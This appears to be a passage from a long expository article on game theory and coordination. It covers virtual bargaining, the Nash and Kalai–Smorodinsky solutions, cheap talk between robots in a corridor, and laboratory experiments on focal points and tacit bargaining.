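Misyak and Chater tested the game on 18 students at the University of Warwick. Each received £5 plus up to £7, depending on the outcome of one randomly chosen game. The students played on networked computers, with a new, anonymous partner each time. They clicked on unlabelled buttons, so words like "cooperate" could not influence them, and they saw the result after every game. They first played 80 rounds of smaller games with two options per player, then 10 rounds of the full game.

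| Player's options | Partner's options | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, boobytrap | Cooperate, boobytrap | 99.7% cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, defect | 92.5% defect |
| Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, boobytrap | 86.1% cooperate |
| Cooperate, boobytrap | Cooperate, defect | 32.5% boobytrap |
| All three | All three | 69.4% cooperate, 21.7% boobytrap, 8.9% defect |

Students almost never bought a boobytrap when their partner couldn't defect, so they evidently understood its purpose. When their partner could defect, students bought one at a rate well above the 7% needed. At the frequencies in the full game, a student could expect about 28 from cooperating and about 8 from defecting. None of the 90 pairings ended in mutual defection, although it is the game's only equilibrium.

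The results fit virtual bargaining better than Nash equilibrium, but the study was small and the same 18 people played each other repeatedly. Giving up a point to set a boobytrap could make defectors more careful in later rounds, which would give even a selfish player a reason to do it. Learning clearly played some part, since defection among students who could cooperate or defect against a possible boobytrap fell from 23% in the first half of the session to 7% in the second. But learning cannot be the whole explanation, because fewer than a quarter defected the first time they saw these games, compared with 72% in the first Prisoner's Dilemma.

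Misyak and Chater also consider two rival explanations. The first is that students may enjoy seeing a defector lose 100, in which case they should set just as many boobytraps when a coin toss chooses the partner's move. Virtual bargaining predicts fewer, because players can't make an agreement with a coin. The second is that people make mistakes, more often when the mistake loses them little, and so set boobytraps by accident often enough to deter defection. To test this, Misyak and Chater suggest a weaker boobytrap that leaves a defector with 25 instead of −100. Deterrence would then require 40(1 − q) + 25q < 30, so players would have to set boobytraps more than two-thirds of the time. Boobytraps set only by mistake would always be rarer than cooperation, so they could not reach that rate. Both tests were left for future work.

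The experiment did not test fairness. The game treats both players alike, and the agreement that the theory selects gives them equal payoffs.

### Bargaining between opponents

A team that maximised its total payoff in the Boobytrap game would choose (cooperate, cooperate), for a total of 60, and would not use boobytraps. Unlike team reasoning, virtual bargaining needs no shared goal. It works even if each player cares only about their own payoff, and the agreement includes protection against exploitation.

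Chater and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gangster and a frightened sidekick. If the gangster hands over a stolen watch, the sidekick looks at it and gives it back, but if the sidekick hands one over, the gangster keeps it. The sidekick may be much poorer and need the watch more, so a team trying to do the most good for its members would let the sidekick have it. But both know how a negotiation between them would end, and they act accordingly. Misyak and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a despot and a servant must carry a table. The servant takes the longer route to the far end without being told, and the despot, too, has to foresee this to pick the right end.

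### When the products tie

In the corridor, both passing orders have a product of 2, so the procedure can't choose between them. Its formal definition doesn't use labels, so it has the same problem with symmetry as any other rule based only on payoffs.

The theory does favour some ways of breaking the tie over others. A fair coin that both robots can see has a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Over two meetings, taking turns has a product of 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 4 × 2 = 8 for keeping the same order. Virtual bargainers would therefore choose the coin or taking turns over keeping the same order, and both pass the test of equal expected payoffs.

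The robots would still have to agree on which outcome heads stands for. Both options have a product of 2.25, so they tie again, but this time neither robot prefers one over the other. The coin has turned a conflict of interest into a pure coordination problem, which an arbitrary label can solve without favouring either robot.

Misyak and colleagues suggest that precedent can break ties too, much as Lewis described, but that it should have less force if one player has a known memory problem. Misyak and Chater add that if *Ford* is the first car brand to come to both players' minds, it is a natural choice to agree on. These suggestions connect the theory with focal points, but they are not part of the theory's formal definition.

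### Why keep a bargain that nobody made?

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises a more basic objection by asking why either of two people should act on an agreement they would have made but did not. It quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote of a hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all".

This matters less when the imagined agreement is an equilibrium. If each person in the restaurant expects the other to take a side chair, their best reply is to take the opposite one, even if nobody made a promise. The bargain just has to create matching expectations, as a focal point does, and it can do so only if both people have reason to think the other is imagining the same negotiation. Chater and colleagues therefore require the bargain to follow from common knowledge. Suppose one diner has not seen the sea for years and the other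 lives beside it. If each learned this privately, neither can rely on it, and a dash for the best chair would seem rude.

The objection has more force in the Boobytrap game, where a player who expects the partner to keep the bargain still gains by breaking it. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, reply that people can treat an imagined agreement as a commitment. A player has to worry about whether the partner will keep it, but can trust themselves to keep it. In standard game theory, by contrast, players always choose the action with the highest payoff from the current point on, regardless of what they had planned earlier.

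The theory covers interactions that unfold over time, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest. Suppose B helps A on days 1 and 3, and A helps B on days 2 and 4. A day's help adds 3 to the payoff of the farmer who receives it and subtracts 1 from the helper's. If both help as planned, each ends with 6 − 2 = 4. But A has nothing to gain from helping on day 4. If B expects A to stay at home that day, B has no reason to help on day 3, and the same reasoning rules out help on days 2 and 1. Under this reasoning, which game theorists call *backward induction*, neither farmer ever helps and both end with 0.

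Virtual bargainers judge an agreement by its *worst payoff*. For each player, this is the lower of what they get if both players keep the agreement and what they get if they keep it while the other player maximizes their own payoff. Suppose each farmer agrees to help for as long as the other does. A's best breach is to skip day 4, which leaves B with 3 − 2 = 1. B has no profitable breach, because skipping a day would lose A's help on the next. The worst payoffs are therefore 4 for A and 1 for B, both above 0. If the agreement instead had B give both days of help first, A could do nothing in return, leaving B with −2, so B would refuse.

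In this version of the theory, an agreement is feasible if neither player can raise their own worst payoff by changing only their own strategy. The farmers' agreement is feasible because if A planned to skip day 4, B's best response would be to skip day 3, and A would end with 2 instead of 4. The (boobytrap, boobytrap) agreement is also feasible, since a player who switched to cooperating would risk getting 10.

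Players then choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains, where each player's gain is their worst payoff minus a baseline. Melkonyan and colleagues give an example with a baseline of 2 for each player. An agreement with worst payoffs of 7 and 9 has a product of 5 × 7 = 35, and one with 8 and 8 has a product of 6 × 6 = 36, so the players choose the equal one. Choosing this way can still leave one player less protected than the other. The farmers expect equal payoffs if both keep their word, but B carries all the risk.

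The farmers have to commit to the agreement at the start and keep to it. If they imagine a new negotiation every morning, A will see on day 4 that helping no longer benefits A, and backward induction applies again. Melkonyan and colleagues show that when players move in turn and see every move, constant renegotiation leads back to the standard prediction. An agent that always recalculates what is best from now on would lose the benefits of the agreement.

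In the *Centipede game*, players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue. Continuing slightly lowers their own payoff and greatly raises the other player's. Backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once, but in experiments people often continue for many rounds. Virtual bargaining can explain this, but so can kindness, and Melkonyan and colleagues present their account as adding to such explanations rather than replacing them.

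### What happens without an agreement?

Misyak and colleagues define the baseline as a Nash equilibrium but do not specify which one when a game has several. In the choice between (10,1) and (5,5), a mismatch is not an equilibrium, so the baseline of 0 used earlier does not meet their definition.

| Baseline | Product of (10,1) | Product of (5,5) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mismatch: 0 and 0 | 10 | 25 | (5,5) |
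| The mixed equilibrium: 3.33 and 0.83 | 1.1 | 6.9 | (5,5) |
| The equilibrium (10,1) | 0 | −20 | (10,1) |
| The equilibrium (5,5) | −20 | 0 | (5,5) |
| Each player's lower payoff in the two pure equilibria: 5 and 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

If the players treat (10,1) as the status quo, they stay there, because any move would hurt the first player. An unfair custom can therefore survive virtual bargaining because it is already in place. The last row applies a rule from Melkonyan and colleagues, which sets each player's baseline at their lowest worst payoff in any feasible agreement. If we count only pure strategies, this rule produces a tie. Including the mixed equilibrium lowers both baselines, and (5,5) wins again.

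The theory is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the baseline. A designer can do this for a machine, but two designers who choose different baselines may create another normative disagreement.

### Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky?

Players with the same baseline can still disagree about the formula. The best-known alternative to Nash's is the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for. It replaces Nash's condition about options that nobody would have chosen with a requirement that a player must not end up worse off when the available options improve in that player's favour.

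The two formulas select different outcomes in the same game if the players can share a random draw. Suppose they play (10,1) with probability t and (5,5) otherwise, with a baseline of 0. Their expected payoffs are 5 + 5t and 5 − 4t. The Nash product is largest at t = 1/8, where the players expect 5.63 and 4.5. The players' highest possible payoffs are 10 and 5, so Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the first player twice as much as the second. Solving 5 + 5t = 2(5 − 4t) gives t = 5/13 and payoffs of 6.92 and 3.46.

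Suppose both players see the same random number between 0 and 1. An agent that follows Nash plays its part in (10,1) when the number is below 0.125, and an agent that follows Kalai–Smorodinsky does so when it is below 0.385. They fail to match about 26% of the time, even though they agree on the payoffs, the baseline and the draw. Baumann uses these two solutions to illustrate conflicting ideas of fairness.

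Chater and colleagues reply that virtual bargaining can work with any theory of bargaining. This flexibility helps it describe people, since different groups may well bargain differently. For artificial agents, however, designers have to agree on a formula in advance. That is easier than agreeing on an outcome for every possible game, but they still have to negotiate, and in the example the first player has a reason to prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky.

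### Measuring payoffs on different scales

The Nash product has the advantage of not requiring the players' payoffs to be in the same units. If we multiply all of the second player's payoffs by 10, as if switching from pounds to ten-pence pieces, the options (10,1) and (5,5) become (10,10) and (5,50). Their products are now 100 and 250, so the Nash product still selects the second option. A rule that maximises the total would switch from (10,1) to (5,50), and one that maximises the lower payoff would switch from (5,5) to (10,10).

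*Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example in which two identical electric cars compete for limited charging power. A common method charges both cars the same implicit price for capacity and gives each half the power. Tripling the first car's costs raises its share under this method to about 66%. Selecting an equilibrium by the Nash product gives the same allocation in both cases, so agents that report their own costs can't get more power by inflating them all by the same factor.

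A drawback is that the Nash product also ignores real differences in need. If the first car belongs to a doctor on call, for whom every loss is truly three times as large, the allocation does not change. A stronger preference counts only if it changes how a player ranks gambles over their own options. A diner who values the sea view at 30, a side chair at 5 and no view at 1 has a better claim to the view than one with values of 10, 5 and 1. Tripling the second diner's values to 30, 15 and 3 would not strengthen their claim.

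### Bargaining power

In virtual bargaining, a player with a better fallback tends to get more from an agreement. In the corridor example, suppose robot A has a detour worth 0.5 to it if the two robots fail to agree, while B still gets nothing. The products are now (2 − 0.5) × 1 = 1.5 for "A first" and (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 for "B first". This breaks the tie, so A goes first every time they meet and never uses the detour. If the robots could use a shared random draw to decide who goes first, the product would be highest with A going first three times in four.

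This is often a realistic prediction about people. In the seaside restaurant, Chater and colleagues expect a chief executive to take the better chair opposite a new employee, and two good friends to choose the side chairs. The theory can describe all of these cases if we change the baseline or the payoffs. But this also means we can't call an outcome fair just because the players would have agreed to it, since even the sidekick would agree to give up the watch.

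Whether the virtual deal is fair therefore depends on whether the baseline is fair. A designer who wants the robots to treat each other as equals could have them bargain from equal fallbacks, even if their actual detours differ. But the owner of the robot with the better detour would then have a reason to install different software. Hall and colleagues likewise treat the benchmark as an explicit choice, which at least lets the people affected see and debate it.

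### Building virtual bargaining into machines

In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) argues that a machine would need virtual bargaining to work alongside people as an equal. It would have to infer who should do what, which actions are acceptable and what a gesture means, with far too little time to negotiate each one.

His main evidence comes from a game that Misyak, Noguchi and Chater tested on people in 2016. A sender can see which of three boxes contain bananas and which contain scorpions. A receiver, who can't, decides which to open. Both players gain from bananas and lose from scorpions, and the sender can communicate only by placing one token on a box. When both know there is one banana, senders mark the banana. When both know there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically mark the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The players got a new anonymous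 partner on every trial, so they had no history to rely on.

Virtual bargaining explains the switch, because the pair would have agreed to mark the scorpion, which lets them collect both bananas. Senders used the reversed signal much less when they knew the receiver did not know how many bananas there were. They also went back to marking a banana when the receiver could open only one box. The experiment is good evidence that people can invent a convention on the spot, but the players shared every gain and loss, so it tested only coordination.

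Researchers have built small computer versions of this reasoning. Chater cites a 2021 logic-based implementation by Bundy, Philalithis and Li, and *Representational change is integral to reasoning* models virtual bargaining with the same game of bananas and scorpions. In that game, the programs don't have to resolve a conflict of interest.

A general version would be much harder to build. *How could we make a social robot?* notes that anything that affects real bargaining, such as status, reputation or precedent, can also affect simulated bargaining. It also cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that even the sale of a single item can be seriously difficult when buyer and seller don't know how much the other values it. Even with precise payoffs, Hall and colleagues find that maximising the Nash product over many equilibria can require a search that may find a good answer but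 isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

Both parties must also reach the same result, so a clever argument does harm if only one of them thinks of it. People can assume that others think roughly as they do, but Chater doubts that a machine can. He also doubted that large language models would gain this ability by learning patterns in text. His examples came mostly from GPT-3, a 2020 model that answered that a blade of grass has one eye, so we can infer little from them about current models. Two copies of one model share knowledge and reasoning, which makes it easier for them to imagine the same bargain. A real test would use cross-play and a game in which the players want different things.

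People may avoid much of the computation. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* distinguishes imagining a negotiation in detail from acting as if one had taken place, often without conscious thought. In 2025, Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI, called *resource-rational contractualism*. *Contractualism* is the view that the right moral rules are those that people would agree to under suitable conditions. A *resource-rational* agent weighs the accuracy of its reasoning against the time and effort it takes. An AI system would estimate what the affected parties would agree to, using quick rules of thumb in familiar cases and more careful reasoning when the stakes or the novelty justify it.

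This argument is about how AI systems should make decisions, and it is a better reply to the objection about computation than to the one about matching. If one robot's rule of thumb is to split every burden equally and another's is to follow precedent, each may come close to a bargain that reasonable people would accept, but they can still block each other in the corridor because their rules can favor different bargains.

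## Theory: cheap talk

Robots that can exchange messages could have the conversation that virtual bargainers only imagine. Messages such as "I'm going first" are *cheap talk*, meaning that they bind nobody and sending them does not change the payoffs. They can still change what players do, because each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Their town has three good restaurants, each worth 3 to each of them if they meet there, and a poor diner at the railway station, worth 1. If they can't talk and the station is the usual meeting place, they may both end up at the diner. But if Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", Roberto expects her there and goes too, and she goes because she expects him to come. Her remark makes one equilibrium stand out, and once both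 expect it, neither gains by going elsewhere. Farrell and Rabin argue that talk works better than focal points in such cases, because a focal point seldom suits the situation exactly.

### When is a message believable?

A message about the speaker's plans is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the corridor, A's message "I'm going first" is both. If B believes it and waits, A gets 2 by going first and 0 by waiting. If A planned to wait, it would not want B to wait too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither, because the speaker does better by defecting and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

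In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann used a version of the stag hunt to argue that a message can be self-committing and still give the listener no information.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits, so she would keep her word. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would send the same message in both cases, so Aumann concluded that it conveys no information. Calliope also needs to be very confident that Artemis will hunt stag before doing so herself. If she thinks the probability is p, she expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits,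 so she should hunt stag only if p is above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of Aumann's argument but still expect talk to help the hunters considerably in coordinating on stag. Farrell argued in 1988, in a passage quoted by Charness (2000) in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, that Aumann's argument is compelling if Artemis chooses her move before her message. It is less clearly so if she speaks before deciding, because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

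Charness tested this on students in Barcelona, with one player in each pair sending a written message. With Aumann's payoffs and the message sent first, senders announced stag in 89 of 90 games and kept their word in 79 of them (89%), just above the 7/8 probability at which stag becomes the listener's better choice. In a similar game where senders had to fix their move before writing the message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports two games in which both players made announcements. In the first, the threshold was again 7/8, but players who announced the equivalent of stag chose it only 45% of the time. That rose to 87% in the second, where the payoff from hunting rabbits did not depend on the other player's move. Aumann's objection therefore holds to some extent in practice, though talk made stag more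 common even in the first of these two games. Both hunters get the same payoff from the stag, so these experiments tested only coordination.

The objection becomes much stronger when the listener is unsure of the speaker's payoffs. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) gives an example in which two firms each earn 100 if both invest. Investing costs the listener 90. It costs the speaker 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 otherwise, and only the speaker knows which. A speaker with the higher cost never invests, so without a message the listener expects at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing, and does not invest.

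Whether talk helps depends on a small side effect that each firm's investment has on the other firm. If investing reduces the other firm's payoff by 1, a high-cost speaker doesn't want the listener to invest and has no reason to hide its cost, so the firms can invest whenever both costs are low. If investing instead raises the other firm's payoff by 1, a high-cost speaker will claim to have low costs so that the listener invests, and no message is credible. As in the case Farrell described, that speaker has already settled its move before it says anything.

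### Babbling

Even a message that passes both tests may have no effect. Suppose robot B ignores everything A sends. Then A may as well send messages at random, and if the messages are random, B is right to ignore them. This *babbling equilibrium* exists in every game with cheap talk. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) points out that adding communication to a game adds equilibria without removing any of the old ones.

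Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. Listeners normally start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This assumption about how people use language does not follow from rationality. It holds for two robots from different companies only if their designers gave the messages the same meaning.

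In Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, messages are informative because players use level-k reasoning and slightly prefer honesty. A level-0 player has nothing to gain by lying, so it tells the truth. A level-1 listener therefore believes what it hears. A level-2 speaker expects to be believed, so it announces its favourite equilibrium and plays it.

### Both robots announce at once

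In the corridor, two credible messages can contradict each other. Farrell (1987) analysed this problem in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* for two firms considering a market with room for only one. Rasmusen (2001) points out in *Notes on Item 30* that the model requires a firm that stays out to be better off if its rival enters than if neither does. That is unusual for a market but natural in a corridor, where a robot that waits gets through only if the other one goes first.

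We can apply Farrell's model to the standard payoffs. Both robots announce a passing order at the same moment. If the announcements match, both robots follow them. If not, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3. The announcements therefore lead to these expected payoffs:

| | B announces "A first" | B announces "B first" |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces "A first"** | 2, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 |
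| **A announces "B first"** | 2/3, 2/3 | 1, 2 |

This is another Battle of the Sexes, with a smaller penalty for a mismatch. As before, two robots that reason identically and have no other clue must randomise. Let r be the probability that each announces its own favourite. If A announces "A first", it expects

(2/3)r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − (4/3)r.

If A gives way and announces "B first", it expects

r + (2/3)(1 − r) = 2/3 + (1/3)r.

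A has reason to randomise only if these are equal, so 4/3 = (5/3)r and r = 4/5. Each robot insists on its favourite four times in five.

The announcements match when exactly one robot gives way, which has probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 8/25, or 32%. In the other 68% of cases, the robots match by luck with probability 4/9. The total chance of matching is 0.32 + 0.68 × 4/9 ≈ 0.62, up from 0.44 without talk. Each robot's expected payoff is 2 − (4/3)(4/5) = 14/15, or about 0.93, up from 0.67.

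Further rounds help surprisingly little. If the robots get another round whenever their announcements conflict, and v is what each expects if the current round fails, the same algebra gives an expected payoff of (2 − v²)/(3 − 2v). With v = 14/15, the payoff is 254/255, or about 0.996. The robots now insist in the first round with probability 16/17, because they lose less when a round fails. As the number of rounds grows, the payoff approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the chance of matching approaches two-thirds.

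If each player gets a in their favourite equilibrium and b in the other, the probability that the players match is limited to 2b/(a + b). This is below 1 whenever a is larger than b, consistent with Farrell's conclusion that even a small conflict prevents complete coordination. Farrell and Rabin report that Rabin proved a related result in 1994 for a wider class of games: with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because they can always give up and let the other choose.

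These numbers depend on what players do after a failed conversation. Ellingsen and Östling accept that the mixed equilibrium makes some sense as a fallback in this game, but doubt that inexperienced players generally behave that way. Crawford (2017), in *Let's talk it over*, replaces the equilibrium assumption with level-k reasoning and finds partial support for Farrell's assumptions about how players use language.

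### One speaker or two

If only robot A can send a message, it announces "A first", B's best reply is to wait, and they always match. A gets 2 and B gets 1. In 1989, Cooper and colleagues found much the same pattern in experiments with people, with the sender announcing their preferred outcome and the receiver going along with it.

| Form of talk | Chance of matching | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
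| None | 44% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both announce, one round | 62% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Both announce, two rounds | 66% | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Only A announces | 100% | 2 | 1 |

Only two-way talk gives the robots equal expected payoffs, but both expect less from it than from one-way talk because they lose so much in disputes. Even B, the silent listener in one-way talk, gets more than it can expect from any number of rounds in which both robots speak. One-way talk therefore gives a higher total, minimum and Nash product. Farrell and Rabin suggest that, because of such losses, a rigid social convention may do better than talk when nobody knows who is in charge of the conversation.

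Whether one-way or two-way talk works better depends on the game. *Communication in coordination games* reports experiments in which two-way talk worked better when the players agreed on the best outcome but needed reassurance from each other because it was risky. The robots in the corridor instead need one of them to give way, and if both talk, both can demand to go first.

A designer who gives one agent the right to speak gets efficient coordination, but also decides who benefits. The designer can avoid this by assigning the right by a fair draw or by rotating it among the agents.

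### Using talk to share the gains

The robots can also produce the fair draw themselves. Farrell and Rabin give a method in which each player names "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If the words match, they play the equilibrium in which A goes first, and if the words differ, they play the one in which B goes first. If B picks each word with probability 1/2, A goes first half the time whichever word it picks, and the same holds for B if A randomizes. The two words then work like a coin that both robots can see, so they always coordinate and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. The messages must be simultaneous, because a robot that saw the other's word first could always pick the word that lets it go first.

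Robots that expect to meet again can discuss taking turns. *Playing cooperatively with possibly treacherous partner* (2013) suggests that players with equal power and credibility often resolve the Battle of the Sexes with the rule "once for me, once for you". The robots then have much less to argue about, because they only have to settle who starts. If tomorrow's payoffs count 90% as much as today's, starting is worth 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 and going second is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. If the robots choose between the two plans as in Farrell's model, and a mismatch gives them nothing for both days, the upper limit on their chance of matching rises from 67% to 5.6/5.7, or about 98%. The plan is also self-committing, since each day's planned outcome is an equilibrium. But if the robots reopen the discussion on the second day, A can ask for its preferred outcome again.

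Whether players would adopt such a procedure is less clear. Farrell and Rabin think each player is more likely to argue for their own favourite. Heller and Kuzmics look for equilibria that survive any further chance to talk, assuming that players won't settle for an outcome if another equilibrium would be better for both. The equilibrium worth 0.93 to each robot fails this test, because both would gain by switching to the lottery. But a test that rules out waste can still allow unfair equilibria such as "always A first", which passes because any change would hurt A.

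The same is true in their main model, where two pedestrians meet face to face and each privately prefers, more or less strongly, to pass on the left or the right. In the equilibria that survive, the pedestrians never collide, and if they prefer the same side, they use it. Their messages reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly. If they disagree, they follow a fallback norm, which can be "always left", "always right" or a joint lottery. Heller and Kuzmics call the lottery the fairest in a certain sense, because it gives both pedestrians the same expected payoff when they disagree, but all three norms are equally stable.

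The strength of a preference is hard to communicate because everyone has a reason to exaggerate it. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*. In their version of the Battle of the Sexes, each player gets 1 for their favourite outcome and either 0.65 or 0.9 for the other, and only that player knows which. When both players can send messages, honest reporting can be an equilibrium. If the reports differ, the player who would lose less accepts the other's favourite. If the reports are the same, both play the mixed equilibrium and mismatch about half the time. Exaggerating is therefore risky, since the partner may report an equally large loss. A procedure that prevented every mismatch would also remove this reason not to exaggerate.

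One-way talk has no such penalty, and a selfish speaker would always claim the larger loss. But in the experiment, about 80% of messages were truthful under both formats, and total payoffs were higher when only one player could speak.

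## Experiments with people

Schelling's puzzles suggested that people can coordinate without talking, but his samples were small and informal. Later researchers ran similar games in laboratories and online, usually with anonymous partners and real money. Some of these experiments only test whether people make matching choices, while those with unequal payoffs can also show who benefits.

### Picking, guessing and matching

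Many people may give the same answer just because they like it. To separate this effect from coordination, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked two groups the same questions. One group was just asked to pick answers, while the other tried to match an unknown partner. People trying to match gave the same answers much more often.

Researchers often measure convergence with the *coordination index*, the probability that two randomly drawn people chose the same option. If m of n people choose an option, it contributes m(m − 1)/[n(n − 1)], and the index is the sum over all options. For example, if six of ten people choose red, three blue and one green, the index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.40, slightly above the 1/3 expected from random choice among the three colours. For the 36 heads and 6 tails in Schelling's sample, the index is 0.75, against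 0.5 for random choice. Like a score based on joint payoff, the index does not show who gains.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested two theories of how people converge on the same answer, cognitive hierarchy and team reasoning. They ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions in each city. Some participants picked an answer, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to coordinate on the same answer. Aharon and colleagues, who later gave the same questions to language models, reported around 50 participants in the original experiments.

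Cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning make different predictions when the popular options are hard to tell apart. Suppose 31% of people pick one painting, 30% a second, 29% a third and 10% a fourth that looks nothing like the others. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player who expects her partner to pick the painting he likes should choose one of the three popular ones. A team reasoner looks for a rule that would work if both players followed it, and may choose the odd painting even though few people like it. If people who are trying to coordinate mostly choose an option that others avoid when picking for themselves or guessing what someone else picked, team reasoning is the better explanation.

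The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham one supported cognitive hierarchy theory. According to Aharon and colleagues, people in Amsterdam who picked or guessed leaned towards options at an extreme, while those who had to coordinate used a different principle and matched more often. The two cities had different questions, so the results don't show that Dutch and English people reason differently. It seems more likely that most people can reason either way and that details of the task affect which they use. The players had no conflict of interest, so the experiments tested only coordination.

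### What ten cents can do

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether a salient label still helps players coordinate when they want different outcomes. Two players chose between X and Y without talking. If they matched, one got $5 and the other got more, with X favouring one player and Y the other. If they didn't match, both got nothing. In a control version, both got $5 for any match.

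*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports the results in the second and third columns below. The last column shows how often players would match in the mixed equilibrium.

| Payoffs for a match | Chose X | Chance of matching | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

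A ten-cent difference in payoffs pushed the match rate below the 50% expected from random choice. The players favoured by X were less likely to choose it than those it disfavoured, so selfishness can't explain the result. If there were equal numbers in each role, the figures imply that about three-quarters of the players X disfavoured chose it, compared with about a quarter of those it favoured. Players on both sides tended to give up the ten cents, so they often chose differently. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players on both sides tried to get it, which also led to mismatches.

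The label helped neither side much. In the $10 version, the same calculation implies that players matched on X about as often as on Y, and that each side averaged roughly $3.50. That outcome is nearly fair if fairness means equal expected payoffs, but it is wasteful, because even the disfavoured players would have received $5 if everyone had chosen X.

In the earlier level-k calculation, even the disfavoured player gains by following the label if they expect an unthinking partner to choose X with a probability above L/(L + 5), where L is the larger payoff. This threshold is about 0.50, 0.55 and 0.67 for the three unequal games. In the control version 76% of people chose X, so the label should have worked in all three. It failed, which suggests that players no longer expected their partners to start from the label.

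Crawford and colleagues proposed that unequal payoffs draw attention to the money instead. Suppose a player expects her partner to insist on the larger payoff with probability p. She gets 5p on average by giving way and L(1 − p) by insisting, so giving way is better when p is above the same thresholds. If she thinks p is 0.53, she gives way when the payoffs differ by ten cents but insists when they differ by a dollar. That would explain why players gave way too often in one game and insisted too often in the others.

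Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked for this reasoning in messages between players. They recruited 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg and put them in teams of two. Each student played eight games, four of them modelled on the X and Y games, and wrote to a teammate to recommend a choice and explain it. Both teammates could then revise their choices, and the computer randomly picked one of the two choices for the team. The message was a student's only chance to persuade their teammate, so they had a reason to explain their thinking fully. Three research assistants classified the messages without relying on the choices alone.

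When the payoffs were equal, many students started from the labels and reasoned as a team. When the payoffs were unequal, most started from the money, and most assumed that an unthinking opponent would take the larger payoff. One student suggested the worse option because the other team would probably go for its best one. Another expected the other team to give up a four-cent difference and so recommended the better option. Both arguments are sensible, but they lead to a match only if the other team stops reasoning at a different step.

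### The bargaining table

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a cue that still works when interests conflict. The experiment uses a *bargaining table*, a grid with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs with known cash values lie on some of the squares. The players can't talk, and they choose which discs to claim at the same time. Each player receives the value of the discs they claimed, but if both claim any of the same discs, neither gets anything.

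Suppose a £5 disc lies near the left base and a £6 disc near the right base. If each player claims the disc nearer their base, one gets £5 and the other £6. Both would rather have the £6 disc, so apart from the options to claim both discs or neither, this is a Battle of the Sexes. Location has no effect on the payoffs, but the players can use it to decide who takes which disc.

Each participant played 24 layouts without learning what their partners had claimed. In ten of the layouts, some discs were closer to one base and some to the other. Ten matching layouts had the same discs at equal distances from both bases, which removed the cue. Half of these 20 layouts allowed an equal split of £5 each. In the other half, one disc was worth £1 more, so the most equal division that left nothing unclaimed was £5 and £6.

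*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) summarises the findings. Players strongly favoured discs on their own side, and many claimed exactly those discs. They earned more in total when the discs' locations gave them a cue, even when the division was unequal, although the cue was much weaker in those games. A later experiment found the same pattern.

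These findings are compatible with the failure of X and Y, because a conflict of interest weakened the cue in both experiments. Location survived better even though the conflict was larger, at £1 rather than ten cents, so the size of the conflict can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is how the games direct players' attention. Players who choose between X and Y have to agree on one of two complete divisions of the money, each labelled with a letter that has no connection to either player. At the bargaining table, players choose what to take for themselves, and location connects a particular person with a particular disc, perhaps by suggesting ownership.

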